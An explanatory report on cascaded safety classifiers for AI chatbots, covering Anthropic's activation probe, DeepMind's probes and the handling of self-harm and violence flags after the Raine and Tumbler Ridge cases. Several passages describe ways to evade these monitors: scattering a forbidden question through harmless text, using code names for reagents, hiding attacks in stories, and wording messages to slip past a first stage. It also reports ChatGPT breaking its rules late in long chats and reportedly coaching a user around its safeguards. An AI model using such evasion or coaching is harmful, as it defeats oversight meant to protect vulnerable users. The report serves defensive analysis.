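Anthropic's system, which Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026, replaced two detectors that worked separately, one reading only the prompt and the other only the answer. Attackers got past the prompt detector by scattering pieces of a forbidden question through harmless-looking text and telling the model to reassemble them. They got past the answer detector by having the model use innocent names, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents.

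These disguises also make the model perform worse for the attacker. When the researchers applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A detector that forces people to use heavy disguises can therefore reduce harm even when it misses their messages, although future disguises might impair the model less.

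Anthropic first replaced the pair with a single detector that reads the prompt and answer together. This made the system harder to attack but raised its computing cost by half. The researchers then built a cascade from two such detectors, with a first stage about a third the size of the second. Finally, they replaced the first stage with a probe that reads the main model's activations. The final system works as follows:

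1. While Claude writes, the probe continuously scores the exchange.
2. If the score stays below the escalation threshold, no further check takes place.
3. If it rises above the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate detector, which Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model.
4. The system combines the two scores: final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.
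5. If the final score is above a second threshold, the system blocks the answer.

The probe adds little computation because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. The probe only multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate detector with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

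The labels used to train such a probe apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful answer and a harmless one may start with the same words. A simple training method would therefore push the probe towards a score of 50% on that shared beginning. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the parts where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger a flag.

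The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work wasn't used in training. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the smaller separate detector and almost as well as the Haiku one. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions than either detector did, a weakness that a second stage can correct.

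Step 4 doesn't require both stages to agree, because a high score from the probe can outweigh a low one from the classifier. The scores are logits (the logarithm of the odds of harm), so zero means even odds. Suppose the final threshold is zero, the probe gives an exchange a score of 4 and the classifier gives it −2. The final score is 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 2, or 1.3, so the system blocks the answer even though the classifier's score alone indicates that the exchange is probably harmless. The classifier still can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe didn't escalate.

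### What Anthropic's tests found

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a "shadow deployment", a trial in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe, which was the first stage, escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The full system would therefore have allowed more than 99% of the escalated traffic. If the probe had blocked everything it flagged, it would have refused about 110 times as much traffic as the full system.

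To test for misses, Anthropic paid red-teamers to look for jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if the jailbreak got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
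|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer detectors | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single detector reading both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two detectors | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then detector | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Replacing the single detector with a cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4 with no visible change in robustness. Red-teamers found about 0.009 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts against both. A newer and better-optimized second-stage detector would have cut compute threefold by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The first stage used a third as much compute per input as the second, but only about 10% of traffic was escalated, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the remaining compute and the next saving had to come from there. The probe then cut the system's compute another eightfold, to about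 one-fortieth of what the single detector used.

The final system's robustness is less certain than its savings. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. None found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give. But one vulnerability is a very small count. At the two-detector cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 on average, with a 48% chance of at most one by the Poisson formula. Even at the old pair's rate, that chance would be about 12%. The comparison is also imperfect because the systems protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties between some of the tests.

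A single red-teaming programme can also miss jailbreaks that other attackers would find. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-detector cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Someone might also find one for the system with the probe.

The refusal rates call for similar caution. Anthropic contrasts the final 0.05% with the 0.38% it published for the previous generation. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that generation's pair of classifiers for this comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so most of the reduction didn't come from the cascade. The refusal rate rose slightly between the last two systems, from 0.036% to 0.050%. The probe mainly reduced the compute for continuous screening enough to run it on everything.

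### Escalating only the uncertain cases

A first stage can also have two thresholds. The service lets a message through if its score is below the lower one, flags it outright if the score is above the upper one, and escalates it if the score is in between. Recall is then:

recall = share of harmful messages flagged outright + share escalated × r₂

Suppose the first stage flags 60% of harmful messages outright and escalates another 35%, and the second stage catches 90% of those escalated. Recall is then 91.5%, and even a perfect second stage could raise it only to 95%. The false-positive rate follows the same formula, so when the first stage wrongly flags a harmless message outright, the error now reaches the user without being checked by the second stage.

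A cascade of this kind can have lower recall than its second stage alone. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested a small cybersecurity model that can work in two ways. It can give a quick verdict without writing any text, or it can act as a judge and write out its answer. The cascade uses the written judgement only when the quick verdict is uncertain. These were the results on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts and harmless ones:

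| | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict alone | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Written judgement alone | 96.6% | 14.3% |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 14.8% |

The cascade missed half as many harmful prompts as the quick verdict alone. But it missed 5.6% of them, compared with 3.4% for the written judgement alone, and it also raised slightly more false alarms. This can happen because the cascade keeps the quick verdict's confident errors, both misses and false alarms, and adds the written judgement's errors on the uncertain cases. For this task, the reason to use the cascade would be speed or cost.

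Results on other tasks varied. When extracting facts about software vulnerabilities, the cascade got all seven fields right in 48.3% of cases, compared with 43.4% for the quick method alone and 38.0% for the written method alone. It cost a fifth as much as writing out every answer. When detecting whether a model had refused a request, the quick method was right 96.5% of the time and the written method only about 77%, so escalating the uncertain cases to the written method lowered accuracy to 82.3%. Mayoral-Vilches finds that combining the two methods helps when they make mistakes on different cases. He works for Alias Robotics, which developed the model, so an independent test would be valuable.

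Kramár and colleagues found a more favourable result for Gemini at Google DeepMind. Their probe for cyber misuse decides the clear cases and defers the uncertain ones to a Gemini model with written instructions for spotting attacks. Deferring about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. They put the cost of a cascade that beats Flash at about 2% of Flash's. If every case cost the same to check, deferring 8% would cost at least 8% as much as running Flash on everything, so the 2% figure presumably reflects fewer or shorter deferrals.

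The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Most of the error bars overlap, and Kramár and colleagues warn against reading much into the ranking. They also drew the cost curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which can make a cascade look slightly better than it would on new data. They don't consider this a problem, because they varied only one parameter.

Deferring more cases to Flash beyond the best point increased the error, because Flash's verdict then replaced the probe's on cases where the probe was more often right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, though larger and more expensive than Flash, was a worse second stage at every cost. Used alone, Pro missed 16.0% of short attacks, compared with 8.6% for Flash, although it raised fewer false alarms. Operators therefore have to test the second stage on this particular job rather than rely on its general ability.

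### When the traffic changes

A cascade depends on its first stage recognizing harmful messages, including kinds that the developer didn't train it on. Kramár and colleagues tested this by training most of their probes only on short inputs and then measuring how many attacks the probes missed in other kinds of input. In the table, "rewritten attacks" are attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro hid inside a story.

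| Detector | Short attacks | Long inputs | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe (averages over all tokens) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

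The simple probe seems only somewhat worse than Flash on short attacks. But it would be almost useless in a cascade that received long inputs, because it averages its score over the whole text, and a few dangerous lines barely change the average. The researchers chose a probe that takes the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, so harmless text around an attack can't dilute the score.

A probe that looks for the highest score anywhere in a text is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long text, because there are more places where one can occur. One such probe caught every attack in the long inputs but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones, so a cascade would send most long inputs to the second stage. The harmless long inputs in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so they would be the most expensive to check. Training on long inputs is another solution. It reduced an attention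 probe's miss rate on them to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

Neither solution helped much with the rewritten attacks. A service that required both the chosen probe and Flash to flag a message would catch at most 57.5% of them, even if Flash made no mistakes. Escalating uncertain cases would catch some of the rest, but not the attacks that the probe confidently scores as harmless. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Google still used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, where they can help against less determined misuse.

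Changed traffic can also mislead a developer who is choosing between a cascade and a single model. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) compared routers, which send each request to one of several models, with the single safest model. Many comparisons pick that model after seeing the test results, which no operator can do in practice, so the single model looks better than it should.

The size of the error depended on how similar the test was to the data used for tuning. When training and test requests came from the same categories of harm, picking the best model in hindsight made the rate of harmful answers look 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points lower than picking one without the test results. When the test used new categories, the difference was 4.5 to 11.3 points. With new categories and 44 models to choose from, the model picked in hindsight gave no harmful answers, while the model picked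 without the test results gave them 11.3% of the time. The router's rate was 8.2%, so it looked much worse than the first model but 3 points better than the second.

Even in the fair comparison, the more complicated design added little. The router sent every test request to the honestly chosen model in 82% to 91% of the model groups tested, depending on how many models were available. The best cascade that Bhatti and Vaddina found without using the test answers amounted to one cheap model.

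Their routers choose which model answers a request, so the method carries over to cascades of detectors but the numbers don't. A developer should choose the thresholds of a cascade, and the single detector to compare it with, on one set of harms and then test both on harms that weren't used to choose them. A cascade has at least two thresholds to tune, so it can overfit the first set more easily than a single detector can.

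Bhatti and Vaddina also consider attackers who steer requests to the branch of a cascade that uses less compute. They cite earlier work in which adding certain words to the start of a query changed where a router sent it and reportedly got past safety guardrails. In a detector cascade, an attacker could similarly word a message to score low on the first stage so that it never reaches the second.

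### Independence between layers

Two different kinds of detector should share fewer misses than two of the same kind. On Anthropic's red-teaming data, Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from the probe and the Haiku detector were less correlated than scores from two separate language-model detectors, even though they had trained all the detectors on the same kind of data. The probe reads Claude's activations, while the others process the text, so a disguise that confuses one kind may not confuse the other.

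Combining the scores of the probe and the Haiku detector stopped more attacks than using either alone, while adding the smaller language-model detector to the Haiku one brought only a modest gain. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight for each pair on the same attacks they used to compare the pairs, which probably exaggerates the benefit a little. However, equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and Haiku pair, so its advantage doesn't depend on tuning the weights.

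In the Gemini results, the chosen probe also missed fewer of the known jailbreaks than Flash, while Flash missed fewer of the multi-turn and rewritten attacks. This doesn't prove that their misses are independent, because both missed more of the rewritten attacks than of the short ones. One detector can be better than another at one kind of attack and still miss many of the same individual attacks.

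Two layers' errors may be independent on today's attacks but not on later ones. Someone who keeps revising a jailbreak until it works ends up with a version that gets past every layer. If each layer independently stops 90% of random attempts, one attempt in 100 gets past two layers, and a person who can make several hundred attempts will probably find one. Once that version circulates, neither layer stops the people who use it. Account bans can limit the number of attempts, and so can hiding which layer blocked a message. OpenAI gives its hired testers feedback on blocks at different stages because the feedback lets them find weak points more systematically than ordinary users could.

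An operator can check for first-stage misses by sending the second stage a random sample of the traffic that the first stage did not escalate. This removes one obstacle to capture–recapture, because the second stage sees some messages that the first let through. Anthropic's probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so checking a random 1% of the rest would add about a sixth to the second stage's workload. People would still have to confirm the second stage's flags, and the sample would not uncover messages that both stages miss.

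Such a sample would also be too small for very rare harms. The earlier weapons example assumed 263 harmful requests a day. If the first stage let 1% of them through, a 1% sample would include one about every 38 days. The same sample would include about 130 cases a day showing signs of suicidal thoughts, enough to show within a week whether the first stage was getting worse.

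## What happens after a flag in self-harm and violence cases

A flag protects people only if a person or another system responds in time and the response helps. In two of the best-known cases involving ChatGPT, OpenAI's systems reportedly flagged the user well before anyone died.

### Effective recall

Effective recall is the share of harmful events that get a timely and appropriate response:

effective recall = recall × chance of timely review × chance of the right response

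The chance of timely review applies only to harmful events that the detector flagged, and the chance of the right response applies only to those that someone reviewed in time. A helpline banner needs no reviewer, so for banners the chance of timely review counts as practically 100%. For responses that need a person, it may be lower than both the chance of detection and the chance of the right response.

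All numbers in this example are assumed. Each day, a service has 1,000 conversations in which someone is in serious danger. Its detector flags 900 of them, along with 8,100 harmless ones. Reviewers work a total of 1,600 hours a day and need ten minutes per flag, so they can handle 9,600 flags, slightly more than the 9,000 they receive. A review helps only if it happens within an hour, and reviewers then choose the right response 80% of the time.

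A service can have enough reviewers for the day's total and still leave flags waiting for hours. Suppose 600 flags an hour arrive during six evening hours and 300 an hour during the rest of the day, while reviewers handle a steady 400 an hour, always taking the oldest first. The queue grows all evening, and by the end of the peak a new flag waits three hours. Clearing the queue takes another 12 hours. Over the full day, 4,800 of the 9,000 flags wait more than an hour.

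| Arrangement | Recall | Reviewed within an hour | Right response | Effective recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady staffing, oldest flag first | 90% | 46.7% | 80% | 33.6% |
| Steady staffing, newest flag first | 90% | 87.4% | 80% | 62.9% |
| More reviewers in the evening | 90% | 100% | 80% | 72.0% |
| Stricter threshold with twice the flags, steady staffing, newest first | 95% | 53.3% | 80% | 40.5% |

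Moving reviewers to the evening more than doubles effective recall without adding hours. Reviewing the newest flags first also helps, but some people then wait up to 18 hours. Under this newest-first rule, the stricter threshold raises recall but helps fewer people than the original threshold, because reviewers can't keep up with the extra flags. If they reviewed the oldest flags first, the backlog would grow every day and soon every review would be late.

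A service could also review the highest-scoring cases first, but this works only if the scores reflect how serious each case is. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, it was usually because the classifier had underestimated the severity. Sorting by score would put those cases at the back of the queue.

### Crisis resources and rerouting

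The fastest response is to tell the person where to find help. When someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT refers them to the 988 crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and to an international directory elsewhere. OpenAI trains the model to do this, so it can happen even when a separate detector flags nothing.

The published results concern the quality of the answers. OpenAI reports that clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in a comparison of 630 examples from difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It doesn't report how many people contacted a helpline after ChatGPT suggested it, or whether they fared better than people who never saw the suggestion.

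The response can also get worse as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules. Two months later, the company reported over 95% reliability on a new set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them.

In September 2025, OpenAI began rerouting some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*). By October, it was instead sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model, to give a helpful answer more quickly.

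The change suggests that OpenAI considered a slow answer a serious drawback for someone in distress. But its results don't show how much rerouting itself helps, because the 65% reduction in poor answers that OpenAI estimated for live self-harm conversations reflects both the improved model and its other new safeguards. To isolate the effect of rerouting, the company could give the same conversations to the original model and the safer one and have clinicians compare the answers.

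### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

A flag can lead to an alert to someone who knows the user. Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's, and OpenAI may then notify them by email, text message or push notification if its systems and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Parents don't get access to the conversation.

The Trusted Contact feature for adults, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, works in steps. FutureFive's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026) describes them:

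1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If the monitoring system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start the conversation themselves.
3. A trained team reviews the case.
4. If the team finds a serious risk, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in.

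OpenAI says it tries to complete these reviews in under an hour, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. OpenAI hasn't said how often it meets that target.

Alerts also work only if someone has set them up. If 5% of the adults at risk had named a contact, and effective recall were 72% as in the best row of the table, a useful alert would go out for only 3.6% of them. Both figures are assumptions, but almost no improvement in the detector could make up for low adoption. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone already in crisis may find the setup challenging. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* makes a similar argument, based mainly on how parental controls have fared on social media: most families get no benefit from such controls, which often go unused or are poorly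 understood.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, also tested the alerts in the summer of 2026. Its 450 prompts triggered two alerts, a result that OpenAI disputes, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). This result doesn't measure recall, because not every prompt in a general safety test should trigger an alert. Some of the test accounts also belonged to supposed 17-year-olds with no linked parent, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, so OpenAI had nobody to notify. To estimate recall, testers would need to count only prompts that came from linked accounts and that experts agree should have triggered an alert.

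In a lawsuit filed in October 2026, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, allege that on March 30 he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that he died 23 days later without the company notifying them (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). If his account wasn't linked to a parent's, the alert system couldn't have reached them even with a perfect detector, though a court might still ask why alerts depend on linked accounts.

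### Human review and referral to police

For possible violence, the response depends mostly on people. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss or escalate the case, or ban the account. A small share of cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

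OpenAI treats suicide differently from threats to others. In August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. According to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told The Guardian that it might be "very reasonable" to call the authorities about a young person seriously discussing suicide if the company couldn't reach the parents. OpenAI's October 2025 overview of teen safety mentions sharing information that "emergency responders" need. But its April 2026 description of police referrals covers only harm to others, so OpenAI would apparently give an adult at risk of suicide crisis resources and perhaps alert a trusted contact, but not notify the police.

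The only published result for police referrals is OpenAI's count of more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. That is about one for every 6 million of the 1.2 billion weekly users it reported at its 2026 developer conference. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't say how many referrals led to arrests, how many involved a specific target, or which countries received them. Without those details, the count isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI referred the right people.

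OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it cited two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. He was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began, and the case can't be one of the 200.

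Anthropic has published even less. Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that the company voluntarily reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks and has not published its threshold for doing so. Brinsa is a consultant writing on his own site, and two cases are too few to suggest how Anthropic usually decides.

### The Raine lawsuit

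Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to public defender Eliza Orlins's summary of their complaint in *Objection*, they allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did.

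If the figures are accurate, low recall doesn't explain what happened. Even a threshold of 90% would have flagged him 23 times, and if the scores were calibrated, we would expect at least 20 of those flags to be correct. A rule that applied after three flags above 90%, for example, would have sent his account to a reviewer, but the complaint alleges that the conversations continued.

OpenAI denies responsibility. PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny* reports OpenAI's claims that he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and that he broke its terms of use. According to Orlins, OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards by claiming to be developing a fictional character.

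The two accounts are partly compatible, since the model may have offered a helpline over a hundred times and also given answers that made things worse. If so, counting helpline messages would greatly overstate the chance of the right response. The claim about fiction could have misled a system that judged one message at a time, but a person reading several months of messages might well have recognized the danger. OpenAI had not yet introduced parental alerts, so a reviewer who did would have had no established way to tell his parents.

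A court would have to decide whether a different response would have saved him, and the filings from both sides are unproven claims. Seven other parties sued OpenAI in November 2025. Four of those cases concern suicides, and the other three concern delusions that the plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at a secondary school. She was found dead at the school (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026)).

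In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed that detection worked in this case (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, an automated system detected the shooter's account and sent it to human review. The reviewers banned the account for breaking the rules on violence, but they did not tell the police because they decided that it showed no credible and imminent planning. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account.

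OpenAI staff reportedly disagreed about that decision. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, says some employees saw her messages as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. This account relies on unnamed sources.

Banning an account doesn't make its user less dangerous. It may even make them harder to watch, since the service can't monitor them until it recognizes a new account, which it didn't do in this case. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) says that a journalist who obtained some of the shooter's conversations reported that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards.

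Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have needed grounds to act, about eight months in advance, on messages that OpenAI's reviewers didn't consider an imminent threat. OpenAI is contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce more documents, which might help clarify what those messages showed (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

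### What changed afterwards

OpenAI no longer expects a user to mention a target, a method and a date before it considers violence imminent. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the shooter's account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated systems' violence thresholds. Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

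O'Leary's letter, dated 16 days after the shooting, says the company began revising its criteria "several months" earlier. So before the attack, OpenAI may already have had a standard that would have covered the account, but not applied it to cases it had already closed. A company can recheck old cases after loosening a standard without a better detector, and the number of banned accounts is tiny compared with live traffic. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for a similar review in March 2026. He wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the national police.

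Referrals seem to have risen sharply. According to Mint, OpenAI had typically made about 15 to 30 a year. It then made more than 200 in one quarter, an annual rate at least 27 times as high and far more than user growth can explain. Looser criteria are the most likely reason, although better detection or more violent conversations could also have contributed.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced further limits on ChatGPT, which will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person. It will also withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers, even when they show no sign of violent intent. Parents with linked accounts can also receive notices about violations involving violent threats (Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). Ending a chat has the same weakness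 as a ban, because the person may still be dangerous afterward.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing any particular metric. To estimate effective recall, outsiders would need at least the number of cases reviewed, the time each took, and what happened to the people in a sample of dismissed cases.

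### Predicting who will act

Predicting whether someone will attempt suicide is much harder than detecting that they are talking about it, because most people who talk about suicide won't make an attempt in the following days. OpenAI says that even detecting self-harm and suicide risk is an ongoing area of research.

Suppose a million people show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and one in 1,000 of them will attempt suicide within a month. A reviewer who picks out 80% of those 1,000 and 10% of the others would select about 100,700 people, of whom 800 would make an attempt, a precision of 0.8%. If the reviewer selected only 1% of the others, precision would still be about 7%. These rates are assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies when doctors try to predict suicide.

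Nearly all the people wrongly selected in this example are still in distress, so a message from a friend might help them even if they were never going to attempt suicide. A police visit is less likely to help. OpenAI's practice of offering resources widely, alerting contacts after review, and keeping the police out of most self-harm cases fits this difference fairly well.

Violence is harder to predict because serious attacks are rare. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Mint, reported that a Texas teenager spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school with ChatGPT, and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and as far as employees know, he has not hurt anyone. That doesn't prove the decision was right, since the risk may have been high and he may still act. But anyone who looks only at Tumbler Ridge will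 underestimate how many alarming conversations end without violence.

### The argument over a lower bar

Suppose a service flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of the account holders would go on to attack someone. With a high threshold for referral, reviewers report three of the ten to the police, along with 100 of the others. With a lower threshold, they report eight of the ten and 2,000 of the others. Under the lower threshold, reviewers therefore report five more attackers and 1,900 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 380 for each additional attacker.

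Many people would accept that if referring an attacker always stopped the attack. But if the police could stop only one attacker in five, the lower bar would prevent one attack for every 1,900 mistaken referrals. These numbers are all assumptions, and OpenAI's count of referrals can't replace them because the company hasn't reported the outcomes.

One argument for a lower bar for reporting to the police is that they may have information that an AI company lacks. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had also drawn attention elsewhere. Roblox, a gaming platform, removed an account connected with a virtual shooting spree, and posts attributed to her on a gore website described an addiction to violent content (CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026)). Each company might reasonably have considered its own evidence too weak to report, but if several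 had reported it, the police could have put it together.

Supporters also compare chatbots with therapists. Axios describes a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT for help with her suicide note, and notes that a human therapist would have had to report the danger. But a therapist knows who the patient is, can ask follow-up questions, and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, while an AI company may know only an email address and has to decide from text.

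OpenAI argues against over-enforcement on the grounds that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family, and that referrals intrude on privacy. Experts quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* likewise urged caution about a new reporting law. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threats to the police, Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that many users were furious that it was scanning their conversations. If people stop confiding in ChatGPT because they fear the police, there are fewer warning signs for the detector to flag, and someone in crisis may also miss being directed to a helpline. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the size of that effect.

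This objection is much stronger for suicide than for planned attacks, since the person most likely to suffer from silence is the one who needs help. It also applies less to internal review than to referral. A company could lower the threshold for a careful second review by experts while keeping a higher one for calling the police. The main drawbacks would be the time reviewers spend and some further loss of privacy. But the shooter's account had already reached human reviewers, so a second review helps only if reviewers apply the right standard.

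### Legal duties after detection

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, was among the first state laws to address chatbots and suicide. According to ConsumerAffairs, it requires chatbots to flag suicidal users and redirect them to emergency help. A helpline message would presumably meet much of this requirement. OpenAI says Adam Raine received more than 100 such messages before the law existed, so such a requirement may do little for people who need someone else to intervene.

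After the shooting, Canadian ministers told OpenAI that the government would legislate through planned bills on privacy and online harms if the company didn't change its safety protocols quickly, according to The Logic. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology policy legal clinic, argues that restricting young people's access to chatbots would leave the main gap open because it wouldn't specify what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour from a user of any age.

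A reporting duty would fill that gap, but its wording would also affect the detectors. If a company were liable only for cases it had detected and failed to report, it could reduce its liability by detecting less. If it had to report every flag, the police would receive mostly false alarms. Lawmakers could partly avoid these problems by requiring companies to look for defined signs of danger, review serious cases within a set time, and keep records that a regulator can sample, including cases that reviewers dismissed.
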